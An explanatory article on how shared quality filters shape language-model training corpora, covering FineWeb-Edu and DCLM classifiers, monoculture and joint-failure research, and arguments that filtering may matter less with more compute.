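# Shared data filters in AI training: what follows when many developers use the same few

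## How the same filter ends up in many training corpora

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, acquires most of its knowledge from text that people have put on the web. Developers discard most of this text, and they choose what to keep with a quality filter, which is a rule or a small trained model that scores each document. Building a good filter takes money and many experiments, and several groups have published theirs for anyone to use, along with the filtered text. Other developers can save a great deal of work by training on text that the same few filters selected, but a mistake in one filter can then affect many models. How serious that is depends on how the filters work and on what exactly the developers share.

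### From web page to corpus

The filtered text is used for pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a language model. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the model to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts and how documents are usually structured. Later stages, such as training on sample instructions, use far less text.

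Some companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, crawl the web themselves. Many public corpora instead start from Common Crawl, a free archive of web snapshots that has been running since 2007. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to the resources and expertise that a large crawler requires. When the paper was written, the archive held 100 snapshots and petabytes of data. Developers who use these corpora therefore share a source before any of them filters it. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), Common Crawl favours wikis, news sites and blogs rather than sampling the internet at random, and it contains far more English than other languages.

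Developers usually turn a snapshot into a finished corpus in five steps, though they vary the order and repeat some of them. FineWeb is a convenient example because Penedo and colleagues documented each choice. They work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for download.

The first step is to extract the prose from each web page, which is mostly code, menus and notices. Common Crawl supplies a text version of its pages, but Penedo and colleagues found too much menu text in it and ran an open-source extractor on the raw pages instead. Small models trained on the resulting text scored better than those trained on Common Crawl's version.

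In the next step, language identification, a small classifier estimates the probability that a page is in English, and FineWeb keeps pages that score at least 0.65. Ziems and colleagues note that such classifiers are unreliable for minority dialects and for languages with little text online. The filter can therefore remove some speakers' pages before anyone has judged their content.

Developers also reuse hand-written rules, which can carry old decisions into new corpora. FineWeb's builders took a blocklist of adult sites and part of the setup of RefinedWeb, an earlier corpus. They took rules on length and repetition from MassiveText, a corpus made for DeepMind's Gopher model, with the thresholds unchanged. From C4, a corpus made from a 2019 snapshot, they took, among others, the rule that drops any page containing a curly bracket. They rejected C4's requirement that every line end in punctuation,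 because it would have removed about 30% of the tokens, and wrote a milder rule that drops a page if 12% or fewer of its lines end in punctuation. Curly brackets are common in programming code, and the FineWeb datasheet warns users that code is probably scarce in the corpus because of the filtering.

FineWeb removes duplicate pages with a method called MinHash, which computes 112 numbers from each page's five-word sequences and divides them into 14 groups of eight. Two pages count as duplicates if they match on all eight numbers in any group. If the pages share a fraction *s* of their sequences, the chance of a match is 1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴, which is 77% when *s* is 0.75 and 98.8% when it is 0.85. FineWeb keeps one page, chosen at random, from each cluster of duplicates. The first round of rules left about 36 trillion tokens, deduplication reduced them to 20 trillion, and the second round of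 rules left the 15 trillion that make up FineWeb.

The last step is the quality classifier, a trained model in place of written rules. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *The Data-Quality Illusion*, describe the usual recipe. A developer picks a small set of texts that seem good, trains a classifier to tell them from ordinary web text, scores every page and keeps the top fraction. If the classifier is ideal and saw equal numbers of both kinds, the score of a page *x* is

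*s*(*x*) = *p*_good(*x*) / (*p*_good(*x*) + *p*_web(*x*)),

where the two terms are the probabilities of meeting such a page in the chosen set and in the web sample. A kind of page that is three times as common in the chosen set as on the web scores 0.75, whatever its merits. "Quality" here means being more typical of somebody's examples than of the web at large, and whoever picks the examples has settled most of the matter.

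### Two public classifiers

The two best-known public classifiers both date from 2024, and their makers chose their examples very differently.

For FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues had Meta's language model Llama-3-70B-Instruct rate the educational value of 460,000 pages from one snapshot on a scale of 0 to 5. The instructions add points one at a time. A page gets the first point for basic information on an educational topic, even if it also contains advertisements, and the third only if it suits teaching and introduces key concepts from school curricula. The team focused the instructions on grade-school and middle-school knowledge so that Llama would not favour highly technical pages.

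Having a model as large as Llama rate all of FineWeb would have cost far too much, so the team trained a small model to predict Llama's ratings. An existing embedding model turns each page into a list of numbers, and a simple regression predicts the rating from them. The team rounds the prediction to a whole number and keeps pages at 3 or above, so a raw score above 2.5 is enough. Of the several cut-offs they tried, 3 gave the best balance between tests of knowledge and tests of other skills. It kept 1.3 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens, or about 9%.

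The small model only loosely reproduces Llama's ratings. Hugging Face's *FineWeb-Edu classifier* page compares the two models' ratings on 46,867 pages held back from training. Llama rated 4,339 of them 3 or higher. The small model passed 2,679 of those, about 62%, along with 834 that Llama had rated lower. FineWeb-Edu can therefore exclude a page because Llama would rate it below 3, or because the small model wrongly predicts that Llama would.

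*DataComp-LM* (DCLM; Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) is a testbed in which researchers compare ways of filtering by training the same model on each result. Its classifier uses fastText, a very lightweight method that classifies a page by the words and pairs of neighbouring words it contains. The team trained it on about 400,000 documents, half of them good examples and half ordinary text from RefinedWeb. The good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions with answers, and from high-scoring posts on r/ExplainLikeImFive, a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple words. The classifier therefore separates these two sources from the general web, though DataComp-LM's model card labels the two classes "high-quality" and "low-quality".

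Li and colleagues based the choice on experiments. A model trained on the selected text averaged 41.0 across 22 tasks, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, compared with 35.7 when the good examples came from Wikipedia instead. They kept the top 10% of the documents that had survived the earlier steps, because this worked better than keeping 15% or 20%. Of all documents in their pool, 19.9% were left after the rules, 13.7% after deduplication and 1.4% after the classifier.

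Each classifier keeps roughly a tenth of what reaches it, though FineWeb-Edu's 9% is a share of tokens and DCLM's 10% is a share of documents. FineWeb-Edu keeps any page that reaches a fixed score, while DCLM keeps only pages that score higher than nine tenths of the others in the pool.

### One page, two verdicts

An invented example is a page on a plumber's website titled with a customer's question, "Why does my tap still drip after I changed the washer?" The plumber explains in chatty full sentences that a worn metal seat lets water past even a new washer, and describes how to grind the seat smooth. A line at the bottom advertises his services. The page is in English, its lines end in full stops and nobody has copied it, so it passes the early steps.

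A page on tap repair would probably earn one point on the FineWeb-Edu scale for basic information and perhaps another for touching on something teachable. A third point is hard to justify, since few school curricula include tap repair. If the classifier returned 1.8, the score would be rounded to 2 and the page would be filtered out.

DCLM's classifier does not measure whether a page fits a curriculum. The page's plain question and friendly explanation are worded much like both of the classifier's sets of good examples, so the page could well score in the top 10% and be kept. But it might be dropped if a developer kept only the top 5%, or ran the classifier on a pool full of questions and answers. Conversely, a dry worksheet on photosynthesis could earn a 4 from FineWeb-Edu's classifier and still be dropped by DCLM's because it reads too little like a chat answer.

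Rejecting the page was correct for a developer who wants only school-level explanations, but a mistake for one who wants a model that can help around the house. For the second developer, the page is part of a blind spot, a kind of useful text that a filter wrongly discards or of harmful text that it wrongly keeps. Filters change the mix of subjects in real data too. When Penedo and colleagues compared 50,000 documents from FineWeb with 50,000 from FineWeb-Edu, its filtered version, the filtered sample had a larger share of history and education and a smaller share of business, law, entertainment and travel. Hugging Face also warns that the classifier may do poorly on university-level or specialised material and can pass on biases of the model that supplied the ratings.

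### Three ways to share a filter

Penedo and colleagues trained more than 70 small models to decide how to build FineWeb, using an estimated 80,000 hours on H100s, NVIDIA's processors for AI work. Running the FineWeb-Edu classifier over the corpus took another 6,000 hours. Few developers will want to repeat this work when the results are free. They can reuse the results in three ways.

Developers can run the same classifier on their own documents, because the weights are public. DCLM's classifier is a single 2.39-gigabyte file in mlfoundations' *fasttext-oh-eli5* repository, and NVIDIA's *classifiers.fineweb_edu* module runs Hugging Face's classifier across many processors at once. A developer who does this still chooses the pool of pages, the extractor, the other rules and the cut-off, and can treat the score as one signal among several, but cannot change what the score measures. Anyone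 who runs the FineWeb-Edu weights on the plumber's page, prepared the same way, gets the same score of 1.8.

A developer who downloads a filtered dataset, such as FineWeb-Edu or DCLM-Baseline, inherits every decision made in building it, from the extractor to the cut-off. They never run the filter and may know little about it. They can filter the text further or add other sources, but the dataset doesn't include the discarded pages. Because the larger FineWeb corpus is also public, a developer unhappy with FineWeb-Edu's educational filter can go back to that corpus and choose again, but to undo the curly-bracket rule they would have to start over from Common Crawl.

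The third kind of sharing is harder to see. Two different filters can be built from the same component. In *FineWeb-Edu FastText classifier*, the developer kenhktsui trained a fastText model on the Llama 3 ratings that Hugging Face had published, partly for speed, and it classifies more than 2,000 examples a second on an ordinary processor. The new classifier need not repeat the original's errors in imitating Llama, but both learned from any bias in Llama's ratings. NVIDIA offers a less closely related variant, trained on the same text samples with different annotations. Even FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, whose classifiers are very different, both use rules from RefinedWeb.

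Developers keep the most control when they share only an upstream source, such as the ratings used to train a classifier. They can still change the type of model, add examples, have a second model rate the doubtful pages, and set any cut-off. Developers who run a finished classifier have less control, and those who download a dataset made with one have the least. But this control helps only developers who know their classifier depends on a shared source, and a team that built its own can easily mistake it for an independent one.

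### Monoculture and single point of failure

The terms "monoculture" and "single point of failure" are familiar from computer security. A monoculture, a word borrowed from farming, is a population of computers that all run the same software and so have the same vulnerabilities. An attack that works on one works on the rest. A single point of failure is a component whose fault is enough to bring down everything that depends on it, because there is no backup. Monocultures are a worry partly because copies make the same mistakes. If three filters each wrongly discard one useful page in ten and their mistakes are independent, all three will discard the same useful page about once in a thousand. If the three are copies of one filter, this happens once in ten. Standardising is also cheap, and a large body of users tends to find bugs sooner. In training data, a filtering monoculture exists when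 many developers' corpora depend on the same few filters, derived datasets or upstreams. One of these is a single point of failure if a fault in it alone would harm every model that depends on it.

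## The case that shared filters are a hazard to the whole field

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that sharing an algorithm can do harm even when nothing goes wrong, whereas the comparison with farms and computer networks suggests that harm comes only with a disease or an attacker. The paper is about employers rather than web text, but much of the later work on algorithmic monoculture starts from it, and it explains why sensible people would create a monoculture.

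### Two firms and one ranking

In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Every candidate has a true value, the same for both firms, which neither firm can see. A firm can have its own staff rank the candidates, in which case its mistakes are independent of its rival's. Or it can use an algorithm that is available to both firms and more accurate than either firm's staff, but if both firms use it, they get the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate still available. Social welfare is the total value of the people hired.

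A small invented case shows what can happen. Three candidates are worth 3, 2 and 1. The rankings follow the Mallows model, a standard model of noisy rankings, in which the probability of a ranking is proportional to φ^(−*d*). Here *d* is the number of pairs in the wrong order, and a larger φ means a more accurate ranking. Suppose φ is 2 for the private rankings and 2.2 for the algorithm. Working through the six possible orders gives the average value of a firm's hire:

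| The firm uses | Its rival uses a private ranking | Its rival uses the shared ranking |
|---|---|---|
| A private ranking | 2.241 | 2.227 |
| The shared ranking | 2.282 | 2.239 |

Each firm gains by using the shared ranking, whatever its rival does. Both therefore adopt it and average 2.239 each, slightly less than the 2.241 they would have averaged if neither had used it.

The loss comes from the second hire. When both firms use the algorithm's ranking, neither hires the candidate at the bottom, and the algorithm ranks the best candidate there 12.4% of the time. When each firm uses its own private ranking, the second firm judges the remaining candidates independently and often corrects the first firm's mistake. The best candidate then goes unhired only 11.6% of the time, even though each private ranking is worse than the algorithm's.

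Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that this can happen whenever the rankings meet two conditions. First, when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list must be worth more, on average, than the second candidate on that list. Second, the firm that hires later must do better when the firm that hires first uses a less accurate ranking. Under these conditions, however accurate the private rankings are, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will adopt even though both would be better off if neither used it.

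The proof starts with an algorithm as accurate as a firm's own staff and gradually raises its accuracy. At some point, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm does equally well with the algorithm or its own staff. If the firm uses its own staff, it would do better still if the rival did too, because a less accurate rival leaves better candidates behind. Both firms would therefore do better using their own staff than sharing the algorithm. Making the algorithm very slightly more accurate gives each firm a strict reason to use it, but both would still do better if neither used it.

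The conditions hold for every set of candidates under the Mallows model, but under Plackett–Luce, another standard model, sharing makes no difference. Kleinberg and Raghavan also found a case with 15 candidates in which a firm does better with its rival's list than with an equally accurate list of its own. The losses can also be small. They were about 4% in one example with two firms, and in another with three firms the average hire was worth 0.551 instead of 0.552.

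Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) have since put a limit on the damage in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*. If no candidate has a negative value, firms that each pursue their own interest still achieve at least half the best possible total value, however many firms and rankings there are. The proof assumes that a ranking is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. If rankings can violate that assumption without limit, the loss can also grow without limit. A quality filter that consistently scores some kind of useful page below junk would violate the assumption, so the guarantee may not hold for such a filter.

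### What carries over to web text

The welfare theorem does not directly apply to data filtering. In the hiring example, a firm that hires someone takes that person away from its rivals, and the entire loss comes from the second hire. Developers copy web pages, so a page in one corpus remains available for every other, and every developer in effect chooses first. A first choice is worth 2.478 on average with the shared ranking and 2.429 with a private one, whatever the other developer does. If only the quality of each corpus matters, every developer should use the more accurate filter.

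This difference leaves the pages themselves worse off. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) points out that when all firms use the same hiring algorithm, a candidate whom one firm passes over can still find work, because each hire shortens the list and the next firm reaches further down. Pages lack this protection when every developer applies the same fixed cut-off, such as FineWeb-Edu's, because one developer's choices can't move a page up for the others, so all of them reject the plumber's page about the dripping tap.

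The errors still coincide, but they mostly hurt users. Someone who gets a poor answer about a tap from one chatbot may try another, but this helps little if both developers discarded the pages that explain the problem and nothing else in their training data covers it. Language models from different companies tend to err together. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between three models' errors on 568 forecasting questions, though shared filters are only one possible cause.

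Developers have much the same reason to share as the firms do. A developer who adopts a better public filter gets a better model at once. The harm from having the same gaps as everyone else falls largely on people who use several models, and testing one model at a time does not reveal it. Kleinberg and Raghavan warned that such losses can persist unnoticed at a low level, because no sudden breakdown draws attention to them.

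### Measuring how often everything fails at once

How serious this is depends on how often several systems fail on the same case. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) provides a measure of this for people subject to several automated decisions, such as job applicants. The measure applies equally well to pages screened by several filters.

Suppose *k* filters judge the same collection of useful pages, and filter *i* wrongly drops a share *f*ᵢ of them. The joint failure rate *J* is the share of pages that all *k* filters drop. Inaccurate filters will have a high joint failure rate even if they have nothing in common, so Bommasani and colleagues divide by the rate to expect from independent errors:

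*H* = *J* / (*f*₁ × *f*₂ × … × *f*ₖ)

A value of 1 means the filters fail together as often as independent filters would, and higher values mean they fail together more often.

If five filters each wrongly drop a useful page with probability 0.3 and their errors are independent, all five drop it with probability 0.3⁵, or 0.00243. If the five are copies of one filter, the probability is 0.3. Out of a million useful pages, all five drop the same 2,400 or so in the first case and the same 300,000 in the second, and *H* rises from 1 to about 123. Each filter is equally accurate in both cases, so testing them separately would reveal no difference.

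This can happen even when the filters aren't copies of one another. Suppose that a fifth of the useful pages are chatty, practical ones like the plumber's, and that each filter drops these with probability 0.9 and the rest with probability 0.15. The average is still 0.3, and the five filters err independently within each kind of page. Yet all five drop about 118,000 pages per million, nearly all of them chatty, and *H* is about 49. Because every filter tends to drop chatty pages, 59% of them reach no developer at all, compared with 90% if everyone used a single filter.

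The highest possible value of the ratio *H* depends on the error rates and the number of filters. Five identical filters that each drop 90% of useful pages have an *H* of only 1.5, even though they all drop the same 90%, so it makes sense to report the joint failure rate alongside the ratio. Both measures also depend on someone's judgment of which pages are useful, and developers who want different things from a model will disagree about that.

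### Experiments on shared components

Bommasani and colleagues then proposed the component-sharing hypothesis, that systems that share components, such as training data or an underlying model, will fail the same people more often. They tested it first with shared data. They trained two models on German Credit, a set of 1,000 loan records, one to predict whether a loan was good or bad and the other to predict whether the amount exceeded 2,000. They trained three more on US Census survey data on 3.6 million people, to predict employment, income relative to the poverty line, and health insurance.

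They compared two ways of assigning training records. In the "fixed" condition, all the models in a set trained on records from the same *n* people. In the "disjoint" condition, each model trained on records from its own *n* people, drawn at random from the same source. They repeated this with four types of model, from logistic regression to small neural networks, and averaged each result over 25 runs.

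Models trained on data from the same people generally had the higher *H*, though error rates in the two conditions were nearly identical. The failures coincided much more for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit that compares only group averages could miss the overlap. In some comparisons, however, the two conditions scored the same or the disjoint models failed together more often, and the gap closed as the samples grew.

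That last detail matters for language models, whose corpora are so large that the accidents of a small sample should mostly average out. But a filter changes the source everyone samples from, so drawing more text does not bring back what the filter removed. Both conditions in the experiment used the same source. The experiment is therefore good evidence that sharing data can make failures coincide, but it did not test what happens when developers share a filter.

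The results for shared models were mixed. For images, the team trained models to detect earrings and necklaces in CelebA, a set of celebrity photos. It trained some models from scratch and built others on CLIP, a large model trained on web images and text, either by fitting a simple classifier on top of it (probing) or by adjusting all of its parameters (fine-tuning). The models trained from scratch had the most failures in common, although the hypothesis predicts they would have the fewest. The probed models had the next most, followed by the fine-tuned ones.

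Bommasani and colleagues suspect that the models trained from scratch had all learned the oddities of CelebA, while CLIP's much broader training protected the models built on it. If so, sharing something broad can be safer than working separately from the same narrow data. This counts against the simplest hazard argument, that any additional sharing makes things worse.

For text, they adapted the language model RoBERTa to four classification tasks, including film reviews and hate speech. Probing, which leaves the shared model unchanged, again produced more coinciding failures than fine-tuning, which can change all of its parameters. A third method, BitFit, left 99.92% of the parameters unchanged but produced about as many coinciding failures as fine-tuning. The number of parameters two systems share is evidently a poor predictor of how similar their failures will be.

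### Joint failure in systems people use

Measurements on commercial products are less controlled but more realistic. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) used an audit of services from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon between 2020 and 2022. The audit covered eleven datasets for recognising emotions in faces, spoken commands, or the sentiment of a text, with three competing services for each task. If the services failed independently, the rate at which all three failed on the same input would be the product of their error rates.

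| Dataset and task | Error rates of the three services | All three wrong, if independent | All three wrong, observed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, sentiment | 13.6%, 21.9%, 48.4% | 1.4% | 4.3% | 3.0 |
| DIGIT, spoken commands | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 2.7% | 12.9% | 4.9 |
| AFNET, facial emotion | 27.7%, 31.7%, 35.9% | 3.2% | 17.8% | 5.6 |
| WAIMAI, sentiment | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 0.3% | 6.5% | 22 |

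On all eleven datasets, all three services failed the same user more often than they would have if their errors were independent. The rate of these joint failures was often about half the best service's error rate, so when that service failed a user, there was roughly an even chance that the other two would fail too.

Improvements to the services did little to help these users. When a service improved, cases that both competitors got wrong made up 27% of the errors it could have fixed, but only 10% of those it did fix. For example, Amazon's sentiment service became more accurate on WAIMAI from 2020 to 2021, but the number of cases that all three services got wrong stayed the same. Amazon's service corrected 78 of these cases and introduced errors on 78 others that both rivals got wrong.

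Toups and colleagues could not find out whether shared components were the cause, because the companies disclose too little about how they build their services. Some cases may be hard for everyone, but difficulty alone could explain the results only if services failed on about a quarter of the cases at about 3.5 times their usual rate, which the team considered extreme. The team also compared two dermatologists with two computer models on 656 images of skin lesions. The dermatologists' successes and failures coincided more than the models' did, so people can evidently have the same blind spots without sharing any software.

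Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) show in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that the amount of excess agreement found between models depends heavily on how researchers account for question difficulty. They re-examined the answers of 72 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Once they allowed some questions to be harder than others, much of the apparent excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it turned slightly negative. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so if all the models lack the same knowledge, the questions that require it just look hard. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, they found almost no excess agreement; it appeared only as they added other companies' models.

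Filters have the same problem. A page that every filter rejects may be worthless, or the filters may all be making the same mistake. To find out which, somebody has to judge the page without relying on the filters' scores.

Hiring provides a closer parallel to a public classifier, since some employers use the same model. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, followed real applicants across many employers that used screening models from one vendor, pymetrics. Of the people who applied for ten positions, the models recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, more than chance would produce. The vendor used 42 of its models at more than one company, and *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* notes that with these models, a rejection at one company automatically means a rejection at another. Similarly, when developers run the same classifier over the same pages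 with the same cut-off, a page rejected for one is rejected for all, although each developer can still add the page from another source.

### What the view predicts for training data

If shared filters behave like these shared systems, many corpora should lack the same useful text. The filter for OpenAI's GPT-3 model suggests what might be missing. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) reports that a replica's quality scores did not match factuality ratings for news sources, scores on standardised tests, or literary awards. *Language Models* (2023), an introductory guide, says such filters favour writing typical of wealthier or more educated people. When only one developer uses a filter like this, another developer's model may still learn from the missing text, but when most developers use it, possibly no model will. In learning theory, *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg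 and Reingold, 2026) similarly shows that if a small group is absent from the data all the models share, every model can fail that group's members.

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) examined four filters for harmful content, which are separate from quality filters. One was a list of sexual vocabulary that the makers of C4 used to exclude pages. Among sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged, this list flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. Two students who reviewed a sample of 500 sentences would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. Not all the filters had this bias. A list of slurs flagged transgender mentions less often, so the harm depends on which list becomes popular.

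On the hazard view, shared filters would also narrow the style of training text, even where no subject disappears. Each classifier gives higher scores to pages that resemble its examples, so widespread use of the same classifier would pull many corpora towards one style, such as that of a school lesson or a friendly explanation. Some of these biases are accidental. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025), a quality classifier had partly learned to recognise document length, and the bias went away only when the ordinary web examples in its training set were cut to matching lengths. Such a classifier can still improve a model's test results, so developers have little reason to look for the fault.

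Narrowing could also build on itself. People publish text that models wrote, developers collect it for the next corpus, and a filter may well favour it if it resembles the filter's examples of good writing. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) calls the feared result "knowledge collapse", a drift towards a narrow and possibly inaccurate set of ideas. Filtering alone need not cause this, but if many developers filter alike, the discarded ideas survive in fewer corpora.

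Finally, a single fault could reach many models. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) compares a flaw in a widely used model to a defect in a part that goes into many cars or aircraft. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) adds that when many AI systems depend on a few similar models, they can share security vulnerabilities as well as biases, and that overlapping training data could make this worse. A popular filter comes even earlier in the supply chain than a popular model. If its makers introduce a bug, or an attacker alters its weights, every developer who uses the faulty version may select the wrong text. Correcting the filter does not repair models already trained on that text. Their developers would have to find the missing or harmful pages and retrain, at least in part.

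## The case that the hazard is small or worth bearing

Someone can accept that developers who share a filter also share its errors, and still doubt that the hazard calls for much action. One reason is that public filters bring benefits that private ones can't. Another is that filtering may matter less as developers gain computing power. A third is that one well-kept system can be safer than many neglected ones in computer security, and the same may be true of filters. These arguments rest on different facts, so one can fail without weakening the others.

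### What everyone gains from a public filter

Before 2024, researchers had trouble finding out whether one filter was better than another. Two groups might report results on the same tests but train different models with different settings, so nobody could tell whether the filter had made the difference. The companies behind Llama, Mistral and Gemma released their models without the training data. DCLM, a testbed that Li and colleagues built, has every participant filter the same pool of 240 trillion tokens, which Common Crawl collected before 2023, and use the same training recipe and 53 test tasks. Since only the filter changes, a difference in scores should come from the filter or from chance variation between training runs, which the team lacked the computing power to study properly.

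Taking part in DCLM can require little compute. The smallest of its five scales needs about 26 hours on one H100 processor. Li and colleagues compared ten datasets at this scale and at one that needs 3,700 hours, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.885. A university group can therefore test an idea in about a day on one processor and get a fair sense of how it would rank in a run that needs 140 times as much compute.

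Some plausible ways of filtering pages did poorly in these tests. Keeping the pages that other pages link to most, as a search engine might, gave an average score of 26.1, compared with 27.5 for RefinedWeb's rules alone and 30.2 for those rules plus DCLM's fastText classifier.

For their main result, Li and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on 2.6 trillion tokens. It scored 64% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. It beat MAP-Neo, the best earlier model with public training data, by 6.6 percentage points and used 40% less computation. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66% but used 6.6 times as much computation. Not all of the gain came from the filter, because the team also added collections of code and mathematics. These 2024 results showed that people outside the big companies could build a competitive corpus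 and give it away, though leading models are now far larger and better.

A small developer without access to such a filter would be unlikely to invent a good one. Li and colleagues ran 416 experiments to arrive at the DCLM classifier. The developer would more likely use an older set of public rules, which give worse results. At the same scale, a model trained on data filtered with the DCLM classifier scored 41.0, while models trained on C4 and RefinedWeb, which were filtered with older rules, scored 34.2 and 36.9. Taking away the best public classifiers could therefore leave small developers with worse corpora and no more variety.

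Outsiders can also inspect public filters. Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, found that near-duplicates made up 33% of a small version of DCLM-Baseline and 83% of a version built from 20 times as many crawl files. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* shows that classifiers of this kind can raise test scores without making a model better at predicting the texts the classifier used as its standard of quality. Outsiders can't run such checks on a company's private filter, so it could keep a serious fault for years.

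Shared parts also make filters easier to compare. *TBDFiltering* (2026) used FineWeb-Edu's rating instructions for a new filter, which chose better training text than FineWeb-Edu's did. But *TBDFiltering* calls the comparison inconclusive because different language models had rated the pages.

This is a strong argument for publishing filters, but a weaker one for everyone using the same filter. A developer can use DCLM's pool, code and tests to build something different and still benefit from the inspection and comparison. A common test may also make filters somewhat more alike, since developers would be tuning them to the same 53 tasks. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks do not cover fairness, safety or performance in many languages. A filter could also discard every page on dripping taps without lowering its score if no task involves household repairs.

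Relying on the tests can even make training data less varied. When Li and colleagues mixed Wikipedia, books and other sources into an early version of DCLM-Baseline, the average score fell from 31.1 to 29.5. The same additions improved models trained on weaker corpora. A developer who chooses data by the average score would leave those sources out, even though they might add to the model's knowledge.

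### Whether filtering will still matter

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) argues that with enough computation, it is best not to filter training data at all. If developers eventually stop filtering, the gaps that filters create will disappear.

They set out to measure how good a model a dataset can produce when computation is no object. Their measure is loss, which is lower the better a model predicts the next token. For a dataset *D*, they look for

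best(*D*) = the minimum, over all *M* and *N*, of loss(*D*, *M*, *N*),

where *M* is the number of parameters and *N* the length of training. Long training on a small dataset means going through the same text many times, and each time through is a pass. In practice, the team trained models of 15 million to 7 billion parameters for longer and longer, until the loss stopped improving much or the computing budget ran out.

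The main comparison used 670 million tokens drawn at random from DCLM's pool, along with five filtered versions. A rule that requires common English words kept 50.4% of the tokens, a rule against repetition kept 45.3%, and an English-language filter kept 28.2%. A reproduction of RefinedWeb, which combines these and similar rules, kept 13%. The full DCLM-Baseline procedure, including its classifier, kept 2.1%.

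The smallest model did worse when trained on the unfiltered pool than on the four more loosely filtered versions, and showed no sign of catching up. With enough training, models with 330 million parameters or more did better on the unfiltered pool than on any of the five filtered versions. The lowest loss, 3.37, came from a model with 1 billion parameters trained on the unfiltered pool. This is more surprising because the test texts came from C4, FineWeb-Edu and a collection of synthetic textbook-style writing, so the larger models eventually predicted even filtered text better after training on unfiltered text.

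DCLM-Baseline's 2.1% amounts to only about 14 million tokens, which may be too few for a fair comparison. But when Mohri and colleagues repeated the test with 100 million DCLM-Baseline tokens, more than the RefinedWeb version had, the unfiltered pool still did better.

The researchers then deliberately added junk. Some of it was web pages with the words in random order, in amounts up to eight times the size of the original pool. The 330-million-parameter model eventually did better with the shuffled pages than without them, except at the largest amount, where training stopped before the loss had levelled off. Shuffling "The capital of France is Paris" leaves "France" and "Paris" together, so a model can still learn that the two are connected. Strings of invented words carry no such information, but they too did less harm as models grew.

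A simple mathematical model suggests why size matters. Suppose a model must learn several tasks whose inputs never overlap, and can represent only *r* separate patterns. Its lowest possible error is

irreducible noise + σ²ᵣ₊₁ + σ²ᵣ₊₂ + …,

where σⱼ is the strength of the *j*-th strongest pattern. A small model has to leave out the weaker patterns, so strong patterns in junk can crowd out useful ones. Once *r* is as large as the number of patterns, the extra terms vanish and the junk costs nothing. Real language models are much more complicated, and Mohri and colleagues offer this only as an explanation after the fact.

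Another of their formulas bears directly on blind spots. It treats a model's answer to a question as a vote among similar training documents. If a share *p* of these documents support the right answer, and a filter keeps a share *c* of the right ones and *w* of the wrong ones, the right answer's share afterwards is

*p*′ = *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*w*).

The filter helps only if it keeps a larger fraction of the good pages than of the bad ones. Suppose 80% of the pages about dripping taps give good advice. A filter that keeps 10% of the good pages and 2% of the bad ones raises the share of good advice to 95%. But if it scores plumbers' writing low and keeps only 1% of the good pages, while still keeping 2% of the bad ones, the share falls to 67%. A filter can therefore improve a model's answers on school subjects while making its answers about taps worse.

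A large model can learn to ignore gibberish, but the formula also shows that leaving text unfiltered would be dangerous if otherwise normal pages contained many false statements. Mohri and colleagues looked for such statements by having OpenAI's GPT-5 mini judge web pages that matched MMLU questions in four subjects. In each subject, pages supporting the correct answer outnumbered those contradicting it by at least ten to one. The check was brief, though, and it covered ordinary web text, where nobody had planted falsehoods.

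#### How much computation it would take

The experiments used tiny pools, and larger pools need disproportionately more training before unfiltered text outperforms filtered text. With the 1-billion-parameter model, the unfiltered text overtook RefinedWeb after about one pass through a pool of 670 million tokens, three passes through 2 billion and ten through 10 billion. Larger models needed fewer passes. With the 80-million-parameter model, the unfiltered text never overtook RefinedWeb in the largest pool.

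From this pattern, Mohri and colleagues project that leaving the full pool of 240 trillion tokens unfiltered would become the better choice at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. They put the largest current training runs at about 5 × 10²⁶, one two-thousandth of that, and cite a forecast of 10²⁹ by 2030. They reached the same budget under two different assumptions, 600 training tokens per parameter and four passes through the pool, but the two imply very different models. By the standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token, 10³⁰ operations would mean roughly 17 trillion parameters and 40 passes under the first assumption, and 170 trillion parameters under the second.

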